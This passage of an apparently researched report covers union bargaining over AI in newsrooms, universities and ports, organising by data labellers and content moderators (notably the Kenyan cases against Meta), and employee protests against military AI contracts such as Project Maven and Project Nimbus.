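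Smaller newsrooms have settled for less. Journalists at three papers in Skagit County, Washington, struck for three days in July 2026 and threatened an indefinite strike. They won a $20 minimum wage, notice of any change to the company's AI rules and the right to negotiate the effects (Fletcher 2026, *Skagit News Workers settle for deal*). The company can still change the rules whenever it likes. One reporter called the deal a good compromise but "not like the real solid ruling that I was hoping for".

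At the Seattle Times, management at first rejected the union's proposals on AI layoffs, according to The STAND, a labour news site. By the autumn of 2026 it had agreed that AI would not write stories or interview people. Seattle Gay News' *Seattle Times employees picket for AI protections and fair wages* (2026) reports that copy editors, photographers and page designers got no such promise, and that about 60 people picketed on 30 September. Kaste's *Seattle Times journalists picket over AI* (2026) describes the same gap. The paper has given up the uses of AI that would most embarrass it in front of readers, but kept its freedom over production jobs that readers rarely see. The union is also fighting over pay, and says most workers would get a raise of under 2% with inflation at 4.4%. It may have to compromise on one demand to win the other.

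The New York Times Guild has more leverage, with nearly 1,500 staff. Its contract was due to expire on 26 February 2026 (NABET-CWA, *CWA Journalists Open Bargaining at the N.Y. Times*). CJR reports that the Guild wants a share of the money the Times earns by licensing articles, disclosure of AI use, and a right for reporters to remove their byline if an editor used AI on a piece without telling them. The Guild still had no deal on 17 September, when members protested outside the paper's 175th anniversary gala (Katz, 2026, *New York Times Staffers Protest 175th Anniversary Gala*).

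A separate union of the paper's technology workers won its AI committee after an eight-day strike, according to NewsGuild's *Guild members are winning strong protections from employer-pushed AI*. Even with the committee in place, the union accused the Times in May 2026 of using AI to monitor members' performance, and filed two grievances and a complaint with the federal labour board, according to NewsGuild of New York's *NewsGuild of NY, Tech Guild take legal action* (2026). The grievances rest on other parts of the contract, which an arbitrator can enforce, whereas a committee that can only discuss AI gives an arbitrator little to enforce.

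Employers can also write AI rules themselves. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom negotiating its first union contract, published its own AI principles. According to Poynter, the union says it never had a chance to bargain over them and filed a labour board complaint. ProPublica says it sent the principles to the union first and got no meaningful edits back. Management can revise the principles without the union's agreement, which it could not do with a contract.

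### Posts that nobody fills

Yale's clerical and technical workers have a stronger notice clause than most, but it has not helped them much so far. In August 2024 the university committed $150m over five years to AI, and late that year it released Clarity, a platform that gives staff access to several commercial chatbots. The workers' union, UNITE HERE Local 34, says Yale never gave the 90 days' notice that a 2022 agreement requires. Its grievance may go to arbitration, according to *Yale clerical workers say automation is eroding their jobs* (Deminne, 2026).

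The union describes "passive automation" at Yale, in which people retire or quit and the university hands their work to colleagues who have AI tools. It doesn't accuse Yale of mass layoffs. One member said she now does the work of three people. Another used to spend half her time writing and editing fundraising campaigns. She said her managers now produce nearly all of that text with AI while she moves equipment and sets up rooms. The union's membership peaked at 4,112 in April 2025 and then fell sharply. In October 2026 it represented nearly 4,000 workers.

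The timing fits the arrival of Clarity, but Yale also paused hiring in the summer of 2025 because it expected a higher federal tax on its endowment, and that would have left posts empty even without AI. AI may still matter because it makes it easier to manage with fewer staff, so Yale may never refill some posts that it once would have refilled when the financial pressure eased. Membership figures alone can't separate these effects. Yale says that using AI is voluntary.

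Attrition can shrink a workforce quickly. If a tenth of the staff leave each year and the employer fills only half of their posts, the workforce shrinks by 5% a year and is about 23% smaller after five years, without any layoffs. A ban on AI layoffs would not prevent this. A union would need minimum staffing levels or a promise to refill posts, which cost an employer far more than a promise of notice. As membership falls, the union collects less in dues and can bring fewer people out on strike.

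The University of Toronto announced that it would save C$20m by not replacing people who left. Its staff union, whose bargaining unit covers over 6,100 people, prepared to strike on the day students returned in autumn 2026, but the two sides settled at the last moment. *The new fight for labour rights in the age of AI* (Wexler, 2026) reports that the contract added job protections and a "letter of intent" on AI, among the first in Canada. The letter recognises a need for human judgement in reviewing employment decisions and for monitoring how AI affects administrative work, but it does not protect anyone's job from AI outright. A member of the bargaining team called it the "first point on the board", which seems about right. The job protections probably matter more, and the union got those because it was ready to strike at the busiest time of the university's year.

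### The docks

Dockworkers have the strongest limit on automation in any of these industries. In October 2024 about 45,000 members of the International Longshoremen's Association stopped work at ports from Maine to Texas. After three days employers raised their offer to a 62% wage increase over six years, which would take top pay from $39 an hour to about $63, and the dockworkers went back to work while talks on automation continued. The two sides reached a full agreement in January 2025, a week before a second strike could have begun, and nearly 99% of voting members approved it. The agreement runs until September 2030.

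The contract keeps an earlier ban on equipment that works with no human operator. Employers can bring in semi-automated machines, such as cranes that stack containers largely by themselves, if they agree to staffing guarantees. Most of this technology is older and simpler than a chatbot, but the contract shows what limits on automation a union with enough power can win.

On the West Coast, a different union accepted the employers' right to automate in its 2008 contract, and several terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach have since installed driverless equipment. The contracts probably explain part of the difference between the coasts, but ports also differ in traffic and available land.

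Few other workers could copy the dockworkers. Dockworkers have the workplace bargaining power that Silver found in car factories, because a few of them can delay goods for thousands of firms by stopping work at one port, and a shipping line can't quickly build another. A Seattle copy editor who stops work delays one newspaper, and AI may be able to do part of the job that night.

### Do unions slow technology down?

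Rob Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that favours rapid adoption of AI, opposes union limits on the technology. In a statement quoted by Malone, he argues that labour's efforts to limit AI-driven productivity will slow wage and economic growth. He would prefer better programmes for people who lose their jobs.

The best American evidence gives the critics some support. *Do Unions Affect Innovation?* (Bradley, Kim and Tian, 2017) compared firms where workers narrowly voted for a union with firms where they narrowly voted against one. Close votes are partly luck, so the two groups should otherwise be similar. Three years later, a union victory had reduced the number of patents by 8.7% and their quality by 12.5%. But patents measure what a firm invents, so the study is weak evidence about how fast a newspaper or university would adopt an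 AI tool bought from another company.

Research on German works councils comes closer to that. Employees elect these councils at their workplace, and the councils have legal rights to information and to a say in some decisions, including those about technology that monitors staff. Genz, Bellmann and Matthes (2019) used a 2016 survey of German workplaces and found less digital technology, on average, where there was a works council. The pattern reversed where many employees did physically demanding work. This would fit with councils resisting tools that threaten or monitor their members and welcoming tools that reduce physical strain. But workplaces with and without councils differ in other ways, so the comparison is weaker than the American one.

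Equitable Growth's *Boosting U.S. worker power and voice in the AI-enabled workplace* argues that strong worker rights push firms to use AI alongside skilled staff instead of replacing them, citing a case study of Deutsche Telekom. This makes sense, because an employer that can't cheaply dismiss people has more reason to find them better work. But one large German company isn't enough to show how often this happens, and American employers face much weaker constraints.

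In Hertel-Fernandez's survey, union members who reported a clause on automated management were more likely to say they understood the tools and had a say in how their employer used technology. Members whose unions had prepared to strike were about 7 percentage points more likely to report such a clause, after adjusting for industry, union and personal characteristics. Hertel-Fernandez acknowledges that neither result shows cause and effect. A well-organised workplace may produce both better clauses and better-informed members. He leaves the clauses' effect on workers to future research.

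### How few workers a contract reaches

American unions represented about 16.5 million workers in 2025, the most in 16 years but only 11.2% of the workforce, according to Axios. The rate was about 36% in education and libraries, 4.4% in computer occupations and 1.1% in finance. Programmers and bank staff do much of the work that AI now does best, and few of them have a union contract.

If the survey's 38% held for all represented workers, about 6.3 million people, or 4% of American workers, would have a clause on automated management. Counting everyone who didn't know whether they had one would raise the share to only 9%. Workers in transport, warehousing and retail report some of the heaviest automated monitoring, but Hertel-Fernandez found that the industries with the most monitoring were not the ones where members reported the most clauses.

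The Economic Policy Institute wants Congress to make unions easier to form, above all through the PRO Act. The bill would fine employers who retaliate against organisers, ban the permanent replacement of strikers, and send deadlocked first-contract talks to arbitration. It passed the House of Representatives in 2020 and 2021 but stalled in the Senate both times. In *A worker-centered approach to policy in the era of AI*, the institute also backs a clearer right to bargain about AI and a bill to guarantee bargaining rights for public employees.

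The institute's more ambitious ideas are sectoral bargaining, in which one agreement covers a whole industry, and boards on which government, employers and workers set standards together. Two other left-leaning think tanks made similar cases in autumn 2026: the Center for American Progress in *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition* and the Roosevelt Institute in *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy*. The situation at the newspaper chain McClatchy helps explain the appeal of sectoral bargaining. According to CJR, McClatchy sets AI policy for the whole company, but each local union has to negotiate separately over what headquarters has already decided.

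Sectoral bargaining would also ease the pressure from cheaper rivals that Hollywood's unions face. If all newspapers covered by an industry agreement had to follow the same rule on automating copy editing, none would gain by abandoning it. But one rule would have to fit very different workplaces. The economist Jeremy Schwartz, whom Malone interviewed, points out that teachers may welcome a tool for planning lessons while dockworkers treat new systems as a direct threat. An industry agreement also can't bind foreign competitors or a start-up in a neighbouring industry that sells the same service.

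The PRO Act is the more realistic of these proposals, but it has little chance of passing without a large change in Congress. Lauren McFerran leads the Tech Institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation. She described federal progress on AI at work to Axios as "baby steps".

### Partners or opponents

Unions disagree about whether to work with AI companies. In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), which has about 1.8 million members, announced a training academy with $23m from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, aiming to reach 400,000 teachers in five years. Supporters could reasonably say that teachers will encounter AI in their classrooms anyway, and that a course run by their own union is better than one from a salesperson. But if the academy meets that target, $23m comes to less than $60 per teacher, which is a cheap way for the companies to introduce their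 products to schools. The funding also makes it awkward for the union to criticise them.

ZeniMax may be the best argument for partnership. Microsoft stayed neutral when ZeniMax's staff organised, and they later won a clause saying that AI should support workers. Unions had some leverage at the time because Microsoft needed regulators to approve its purchase of another games company, Activision Blizzard. It signed a neutrality agreement with the ZeniMax staff's union in 2022. An AI company that didn't need regulators' approval might offer money for training without agreeing to recognise a union.

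Unions disagree about whether to slow the AI industry itself. Arria (2026), in *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI*, reports that National Nurses United, the Association of Flight Attendants and the American Association of University Professors back a bill to pause data centre construction until federal safeguards exist. Arria also quotes a Politico headline about unions that favour the industry: "Voters fear AI. Unions want the jobs." Data centres bring work for electricians and other building trades now, while the office jobs that AI may remove mostly belong to people in other unions or in none. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *Why Isn’t American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?*, also finds that many unions see reasons to support the industry despite the predicted job losses.

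Some unions both bargain over AI companies' products and campaign against their data centres, even while taking the companies' money. The AFT's bargaining toolkit, AFT (2026), points members to contract language from Kresge's inventory, arranged around a wish list that the AFT wrote with the university professors' association. That association belongs to the AFT and supports the data centre pause.

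## Can the people who label data and moderate content for AI organise?

Data workers have organised in several countries but have won very little that binds the companies using their work. They have got furthest in Kenya, where courts have allowed former Facebook moderators to sue Facebook's owner, Meta, even though a contractor employed them. The first of those cases began in May 2022 and has not yet reached judgment. Meanwhile, companies have moved work to other contractors and countries, or automated more of it.

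### Essential work, replaceable workers

AI developers rely on human judgement to teach a model what they want from it. Annotators outline pedestrians in video for self-driving cars, or mark text as abusive. Raters score a chatbot's answers, and developers use the scores to improve the next version. Moderators decide whether a post breaks a platform's rules, and their decisions can also train the software that filters posts. Workers in Nairobi read and labelled violent and sexual passages so that OpenAI could train a filter to help ChatGPT avoid such text.

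Sama, an outsourcing company based in San Francisco, employed those workers. *In Nairobi’s Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) describes it as the middleman that provided most of Facebook's moderation for Africa. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, some of the moderators told the Associated Press that they earned 60,000 shillings ($414) a month for watching horrific content eight hours a day.

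At that wage, a moderator earns about $5,000 a year. Even if replacing one cost half a year's pay, replacing all 187 people now suing Meta would cost about $465,000, less than the cost of replacing one engineer in the earlier example. A platform can easily replace individual moderators, even though it cannot do without moderation.

Some moderators are harder to replace because of the languages they speak. Sama recruited across Africa because it needed people who understood what Facebook's users were posting, and few people in Nairobi can moderate posts in Tigrinya. But many of these recruits were migrants who needed the job to stay in Kenya, so losing it could also mean leaving the country and the court case.

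Outsourcing makes bargaining harder because the contractor signs the employment contract while its client largely sets the budget and the work. TechCabal's *Kenya proposes new law to hold outsourcing firms liable for employee claims* reports that three Sama workers claimed they earned $2 an hour, while business partners had proposed $12. If a client paid $12, doubling the wage would raise its bill by only a sixth. The client could probably afford that, but it can refer the workers to the contractor and change contractors if the price goes up.

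### Four years in the Kenyan courts

Daniel Motaung, a South African who lost his job at Sama after trying to organise his colleagues, brought the first case. He says he earned about $2.20 an hour to review posts that included beheadings and child abuse, and that the job adverts did not warn of such content. Sama called his allegations "disappointing and inaccurate", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya*. Motaung wants the court to protect moderators' union rights and order an independent audit of Sama's Nairobi office.

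In January 2023 Sama announced that it would stop moderating Facebook. Meta gave the work to Majorel, a Luxembourg company, and more than 180 moderators sued. According to MyJoyOnline, they say they lost their jobs for trying to form a union and that Majorel then refused to consider hiring them. That May, over 150 moderators voted to form a union. Sama had stopped the Facebook work by then, so those who had lost their jobs there no longer had an employer to bargain with.

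In June 2023 a Nairobi judge called Facebook the moderators' "true employer". In *Huge ruling in Kenyan court threatens global model of outsourced content moderation* (2023), Foxglove, a British legal campaign group that supports the claimants, describes this as probably the first such ruling in the world. The judge also ordered that 260 moderators keep their jobs, according to NTV Kenya's *Court holds Meta the “true employer” of 260 moderators*.

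These orders were temporary, pending a trial, and proved hard to enforce. A guest on Tech Policy Press accused Meta and Sama of ignoring orders to keep paying the moderators. Settlement talks collapsed, and two months later the judge refused the moderators' request to hold Meta in contempt, finding that the company had used lawful means to deal with their situation (JURIST, *Kenya judge dismisses contempt of court charges against Meta*, 2023).

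Meta argued throughout that Kenyan courts had no power over a foreign company, but it lost that argument on appeal in September 2024. Newsday reported that the moderators were seeking $1.6bn. That is more than $8m each, probably far more than they could expect to receive. In April 2026 the labour court ordered a Meta director and several other witnesses to face cross-examination over their written statements. Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026) reports that the case was then waiting for a hearing date. Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* reports that another 30 former moderators have sued for 3.6bn shillings.

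The Nairobi office has also exposed Meta to a claim by two Ethiopians and a Kenyan legal institute that the company amplified hatred during the Tigray war. Gathimba (2026) explains in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that the High Court took the case because Facebook had a moderation centre in Nairobi when the petitioners filed it. This gives people harmed by a platform a new way to sue it, but it also gives platforms a reason to put such offices elsewhere.

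### Kenya's government takes a side

President William Ruto wanted to keep the outsourcing jobs. *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech* (Otieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026) reports that in December 2024 he told Sama's representatives that the government had changed the law and nobody would be able to take them to court again. He also said the company had planned to move to Uganda "because many of us were giving them trouble", according to The Standard's *Ruto's push to protect Big Tech sparks constitutional showdown*.

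*The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024* (Mzalendo, 2024) makes an outsourcing company "responsible for any claim raised by an employee" about the employment contract, so it does not protect Sama. The company cannot defend itself by pointing out that someone else benefited from the work. This could help workers whose contractor blames its client. The bill also recognises remote outsourcing staff as employees.

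Campaigners object that the bill leaves out the client. It does not expressly give Meta immunity, and a court might still decide that Meta controlled the work so closely that it was an employer. But the bill defines an employer as someone who "has entered into a contract of service", which Meta would say it never did. If the court agreed with Meta, workers who won damages might have to collect them from a contractor with much less money.

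The bill's sponsor, Senator Aaron Cheruiyot, said it would attract investors and comply with Kenya's labour laws, according to Kenyans.co.ke. Tech workers challenged the Senate's vote in the High Court in September 2025, and gig workers' leaders were still asking the National Assembly to amend the bill in July 2026 (Kipruto 2026, *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections*). Otieno and colleagues report that parliament approved the liability change that August. In a poor country that competes for outsourcing contracts, parliament may undo what workers win in court, because the threat to move jobs sways governments as well as workers.

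Kenyan judges have been more helpful. Omelo and Nyarianya report in *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers* that a court ruled in 2026 that outsourced workers may join unions and benefit from collective agreements at their workplace. The second right helps moderators only if their workplace has a collective agreement.

### Raters and moderators in richer countries

American raters have more legal protection and much better pay than Kenyan moderators, but they too work for contractors rather than the AI company. Bargaining with one employer at a time works badly in an industry of subcontractors. Google contractors at HCL in Pittsburgh still formed a union in 2019, which Sum and colleagues describe as the first officially recognised tech union in the United States. US labour officials then accused HCL of moving some of their work to Poland in response to the union,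 and the workers won a collective agreement in 2021.

Raters at Appen, another Google contractor, won a rise from about $10 an hour to at least $14 in 2023 after a public campaign. One of them, Ed Stackhouse, then wrote to Congress that Google's chatbot could become dangerous because raters had too little time to check its answers. Appen dismissed him and five colleagues but offered them their jobs back after they complained to the federal labour board. Google ended its contract with Appen in 2024.

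GlobalLogic supplied Google with more specialised raters, many with advanced degrees, to work on its Gemini models. Some earned around $30 an hour, while colleagues hired through a further layer of subcontractors earned about $20 for similar work. WIRED reported in September 2025 that GlobalLogic had laid off more than 200 raters during a dispute over pay and conditions, and that two had complained to the labour board. Google replied that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors, as the employers, were responsible for working conditions. Internal documents suggested that the raters were also training a system to rate answers automatically. Their degrees made them harder to replace than most data workers, but that advantage does not last long if their job includes training a system to do the same work.

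TikTok's moderators in Berlin and London worked directly for TikTok, so they did not have to argue about who their employer was. The company planned to close the Berlin team of about 150 and shift its work to AI and contractors. The moderators went on strike in July 2025. By then their union, ver.di, was bargaining mainly over the terms of the closure, seeking severance worth three years' pay and a longer notice period. TikTok refused to negotiate with it. Under German law, a works council can still take a dispute over redundancy terms to a conciliation board, which can impose a binding settlement.

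In August 2025, TikTok announced cuts affecting several hundred moderators in London, about a week before a vote on union recognition. TikTok said it was concentrating the work in fewer places and using more AI. Dismissed moderators later took legal action, alleging that the company wanted to break the union, which TikTok denies. A strike or a recognition vote gives workers little leverage over an employer that has already decided it can manage without their office.

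### Organising across borders

Data workers who find jobs through an online platform may not have an employer. Remotasks, a labelling platform owned by the American company Scale AI, cut off its Kenyan workers in March 2024 with very little warning. Kenyan annotators have since formed the Data Labelers Association, which can support and speak for its members without an employer's recognition. Nation's *Kenyan draft law sparks outrage for shielding tech companies from lawsuits* shows that its president, Joan Kinyua, appeared with moderators in August 2025 to oppose the liability bill. The association has given scattered workers a way to speak publicly, but it could not stop the bill and has no collective agreement to enforce.

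Moderators' unions from nine countries, including Kenya, Ghana, Turkey and the Philippines, launched a global alliance in Nairobi in April 2025. They want platforms to require the same standards from every contractor, including living wages, realistic quotas and mental health care. Common standards matter because a union in one country can achieve little if the work moves to another. By then, Meta's African moderation had reached Accra, in Ghana, where Majorel's moderators were preparing their own lawsuits over psychological harm. But the alliance can only coordinate its members' demands. To stop platforms from moving the work, it would need unions in most of the places they might go, and those unions would have to refuse the transferred work even when their own members needed jobs.

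### Pressure without a strike

Publicity has sometimes worked faster than the courts. In November 2022, Colombia's labour ministry began investigating Teleperformance, a French outsourcing firm that moderated TikTok videos there. Teleperformance's shares fell by about a third in a day. Within weeks, the company signed an agreement with UNI Global Union, an international federation, promising to respect its workers' right to organise. UNI had already put the company on notice under a 2017 French law that holds large firms responsible for abuses in their supply chains.

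The agreement does not set pay, so it falls far short of a collective agreement. The threat from investors probably mattered more than the French law. Teleperformance later bought Majorel, so the Accra moderators' complaints arose inside a corporate group that had made this promise. The European Union adopted a broader supply-chain law in 2024 but has since narrowed and delayed it.

American unions have tried to make the client company bargain as a "joint employer", one that shares control over the workers' conditions. In 2023 the US labour board accepted this argument for YouTube Music contractors in Texas, who worked for Google through the firm Cognizant. They voted unanimously for a union. Google refused to bargain and appealed, and in early 2024 the Cognizant contract expired and more than 40 people lost their jobs. A joint-employer ruling can oblige a company to negotiate, but it is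 of little use to workers if the company can let their contract expire before negotiating.

Campaigners in Kenya have turned to regulation for this reason. Ngugi (2026) reports in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* that the Oversight Lab, a human rights group, called in November 2026 for compensation, investigations and tighter rules for the whole outsourcing industry. Such rules would also protect people who never join a union, but parliament would have to pass them, and it has just sided with the industry.

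### Do data workers see harms that engineers miss?

Supporters of these workers often argue that the workers notice dangers that better-paid staff can't see. There is some reason to believe this. Sum and colleagues cite research finding that engineers feel cut off from the consequences of their work because the industry divides it into so many parts. Stackhouse, who warned about the chatbot, knew how few minutes a rater had for each answer, which an engineer looking at average scores could easily miss.

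Data workers often know more about what a system does to particular people, but engineers and managers often know more about why the company allows it. For example, a moderator can recognise that a post in Amharic is a call for violence. But Gathimba says that Facebook preferred milder measures to removing such posts in Ethiopia because it wanted to protect its engagement figures. Moderators working through a queue would not see that decision being made. Much of the public evidence about the decision came from internal documents, some of which Frances Haugen, a product manager, disclosed in 2021.

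In February 2026 two Swedish newspapers, Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten, reported that Sama's annotators in Nairobi were labelling footage from Meta's camera glasses that showed wearers' private lives, including people undressing. Meta's engineers may well have known that contractors reviewed some recordings, but the annotators watched them and told reporters. In April Sama announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi after losing its Meta contract, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). The timing does not prove that Meta was retaliating, but annotators at other contractors could reasonably conclude that they and a thousand colleagues might lose their jobs if they talk to a journalist.

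## What did protests against military AI contracts achieve between 2018 and 2025?

Engineers at large technology firms are much harder to replace than annotators, and some have used that position to object to military customers. Their biggest success came in 2018, when Google decided to give up a Pentagon contract and promised not to build AI for weapons. The Pentagon then bought the work from other companies, and Google withdrew the promise in 2025. Later protests at Google and Microsoft mostly failed, and protesters lost their jobs over several of them. Microsoft did cut off some services to an Israeli military unit in 2025, but probably more because of a newspaper investigation than the staff campaign.

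### What Google built for the Pentagon

The US Defense Department started Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. According to Conger and Cameron's *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, software would detect vehicles and other objects in as many as 38 categories and help the military track people as they came and went. Human analysts would review what it flagged. Google joined in September 2017. It supplied machine-learning tools, and its engineers worked with the military to improve the product.

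Google described its software for analyzing drone footage as "for non-offensive uses only", and the software did not fire anything. But The Intercept (2018) reported that the military wanted to analyze the footage faster partly to aim its air strikes on the Islamic State better. An engineer who improved the software was helping to find people the military might kill, even though someone else decided whether to kill them.

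Google kept the deal quiet. Another company, ECS Federal, held the contract with the Pentagon, and the terms barred press releases without both sides' consent. Google executives expected trouble. The head scientist of Google's cloud business called the subject "red meat to the media" in emails published in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018).

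### From leak to withdrawal

Many Google staff learned of Maven in early 2018, when information about it appeared on an internal mailing list. Gizmodo reported the story in March. Employees soon petitioned Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology", according to Fortune (2018). Over 3,000 employees had signed by April, and almost 4,000 eventually did. They also warned that Maven would damage Google's brand and "its ability to compete for talent", according to Silicon UK's *Microsoft, Amazon Win Project Maven Contracts*.

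More than 700 academics signed a letter in support. About a dozen employees had resigned by mid-May, although Engadget's *Google reportedly won’t renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018) put the number in the dozens.

On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran the cloud business, told staff that Google would let the contract lapse in March 2019. She also said that the backlash had been bad for the company, Engadget reported. Executives rarely admit that much, so her statement is unusually good evidence that the protest caused the concession. The petition had asked Google to cancel the contract, but the company kept working on Maven for another nine months.

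### How much Google gave up

Greene had told staff that the contract was worth "only" $9m. According to the leaked emails, Google's share was $15m over 18 months. In one, a member of its defence sales team expected a budget of $250m a year as the programme grew. The Intercept interpreted the $250m as Google's future revenue, but it could also have been the Pentagon's spending on the whole programme, which Google would have shared with other suppliers.

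If replacing an engineer cost an illustrative $500,000, 30 departures, or about one in every 130 people who signed, would have cancelled out $15m. Cancelling out $250m would have taken 500 departures, or one signer in eight, and far more if the revenue had continued for years. Considering only the small contract therefore makes the decision seem easier than it was. The sales team also saw Maven as a way into a Pentagon cloud contract worth $10bn over ten years. Google dropped out of the bidding for that contract in October 2018, saying that the work might conflict with its new principles and that it lacked some of the required security certifications. The missing certifications suggest that Google might not have won anyway.

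### What the AI Principles ruled out

A week after Greene's announcement, Google published its AI Principles, which listed applications it would not pursue. These included weapons "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to ...", and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Google added that it would keep working with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity, recruitment, and search and rescue.

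Google's new rules promised much less than the petition had asked for. The petition's phrase "warfare technology" would plainly cover software that analyses drone footage for the military. Google's wording might not, because the company could argue that the software's principal purpose was to label images. Google had been calling Maven non-offensive, so it could arguably have signed the same contract again without breaking the new rules. Its own executives would also decide what the rules meant, and no employee, court or regulator could enforce them.

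### Who took over Maven

The protests only partly achieved the narrow aim of keeping Google's technology out of Maven. In March 2019 a Google executive told staff by email that another technology company would take over the work. The Intercept (2019), which obtained the email, reported that this unnamed company would run part of the work on Google's ordinary cloud servers. Google's internal ethics review had approved the arrangement.

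Several firms then worked on the programme.

| Company | Involvement in Maven | Reported value |
|---|---|---|
| Google | September 2017 to March 2019 | $15m expected over 18 months |
| Anduril | Reported in March 2019 | Not reported |
| Microsoft | From 2019 | $30m |
| Amazon | From 2020 | $20m |
| Palantir | Reported in December 2019; a further contract ran from September 2020 to November 2022 | $91.2m for the later contract |

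The details come from Engadget's *Palmer Luckey's firm wins Pentagon drone AI contract* (2019), Data Center Dynamics, The Next Web's *Palantir took over Project Maven* (2019) and Poulson's *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool* (2023). Together, Microsoft, Amazon and Palantir received contracts worth about nine times what Google had expected from its first 18 months. Jack Poulson, a former Google scientist who studies military contracts, doubts that any one firm "took over" from Google, since Amazon and Microsoft also did substantial work. The leaked emails support his view. They show that Amazon already handled some of Maven's computing in 2017, so the Pentagon had less work to replace than the headlines about Google suggested.

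The replacement did not go entirely smoothly, and Poulson notes that the contribution of one start-up, Rebellion Defense, was reportedly a failure. But any delay was small compared with the programme's later growth. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the Palantir-built platform that came out of the project. An officer can use it to pick a target that the software has detected, compare the available aircraft or weapons, and order the strike. In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, the US military used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets. By September it had over 100,000 users, according to Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026), and a Pentagon official credited it with helping to hit 13,000 targets in 38 days.

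The protest changed what Google did for some years but barely changed what the Pentagon could do. How far that counts as failure depends on what the protesters wanted. Engineers who mainly wanted no part in drone strikes got most of what they wanted, while the protest probably achieved nothing for those who wanted fewer strikes.

### Microsoft's army headset

Microsoft employees also protested against a military contract in February 2019. The company had won a contract worth about $480m to adapt its HoloLens headset for the US Army, which wanted soldiers to detect and engage enemies faster. In an open letter, employees called on Microsoft to cancel the contract, stop developing weapons technology and set up an independent ethics board. At most a few hundred employees signed it. Within days the chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied that Microsoft would not withhold technology from elected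 institutions in democracies.

Microsoft's contract was much bigger than Google's, and fewer people protested against it. If 300 people had resigned, replacing them at $500,000 each would have cost $150m, less than a third of the contract's value. Before the protest, in October 2018, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had also committed the company in writing to keep selling to the military, and said that employees who objected could ask to work on something else. That offer gave objectors a way to avoid the work without leaving, which probably made some less likely to resign or campaign.

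In 2021 the army signed a follow-on deal with Microsoft worth up to $21.9bn over ten years. The headsets then had technical problems, and some soldiers felt sick while wearing them. Anduril took over the programme in 2025. The headsets' faults did more to end Microsoft's role than the employees' letter did.

### Project Nimbus

Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government worth about $1.2bn, in 2021. Workers at both companies published an anonymous letter asking them to cancel it because they feared Israel would use the services against Palestinians. The workers had only Google's principles to rely on. Israeli officials had anticipated such pressure, and said when they announced the deal that its terms would prevent the companies from shutting off services in response to a boycott.

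The campaign group No Tech for Apartheid kept campaigning, and on 16 April 2024 employees occupied parts of Google's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California. Police arrested nine of them. Google dismissed 28 people the next day and about 50 within a week, saying they had disrupted colleagues' work. Some of those dismissed said they had only watched or stood nearby, and workers complained to the federal labour board. Google did not give up the contract.

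A month later, nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, took a quieter approach. In a letter dated 16 May, they argued that Google's military contracts broke its AI Principles. They asked the company to end the contracts, investigate how armed forces were using DeepMind's technology and create a new body to oversee such uses. The signatories made up about 5% of the laboratory's staff, according to Hale's *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts*.

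Google told Hale that Israeli ministries used Nimbus for work on its commercial cloud, and that the contract was not aimed at secret material or at military tasks involving weapons or intelligence. One signatory complained that the statement was "so specifically unspecific that we are all none the wiser". In 2018 staff knew what the Maven software did because colleagues were building it, but a cloud customer runs its own programs on rented servers, so even Google's engineers might not know whether anyone was breaking the principles. The Maven dispute had not exposed this weakness. The signatories were among the hardest people in the company to replace, but by August, when TIME revealed the letter, Google had met none of their demands.

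### Microsoft and the Israeli military

In 2024, Microsoft employees began a campaign called No Azure for Apartheid, named after Microsoft's cloud service, to stop the company from supplying the Israeli military. Microsoft dismissed two of them that October after a vigil for Palestinians at its headquarters, and others in 2025 after they interrupted company events, including its fiftieth anniversary celebration. In May 2025, Microsoft said a review had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but conceded that it could not see what customers did on their own systems.

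On 6 August the Guardian, working with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's electronic spying agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers in Europe. Microsoft ordered a new review nine days later. Protesters camped at its headquarters that month and occupied Brad Smith's office, and Microsoft dismissed several more employees. On 25 September Smith announced that Microsoft had disabled some cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

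The timing suggests that the press was the main cause of Microsoft's partial withdrawal. More than a year of staff protest had produced a review that cleared the company, while the Guardian's report led to the withdrawal in seven weeks. Smith thanked the newspaper and said that its sources had information Microsoft could not get. He also cited the company's rule against helping with mass surveillance of civilians. The reporters had supplied evidence that a customer was breaking that rule, a kind of evidence the DeepMind staff had lacked.

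But the protests and the press investigation overlapped. The Guardian relied partly on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with people at the company, so some employees may have had more influence as sources than others did as protesters. The campaign had also made the subject embarrassing before the story appeared. Microsoft would probably have acted on the investigation without the sit-ins, but probably not on the sit-ins alone.

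Microsoft's concession was limited. The company kept its other contracts with the Israeli military, and the Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had quickly moved its data and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. If the unit did so, Amazon replaced Microsoft much as several firms had replaced Google on Maven.

### When does this kind of activism succeed?

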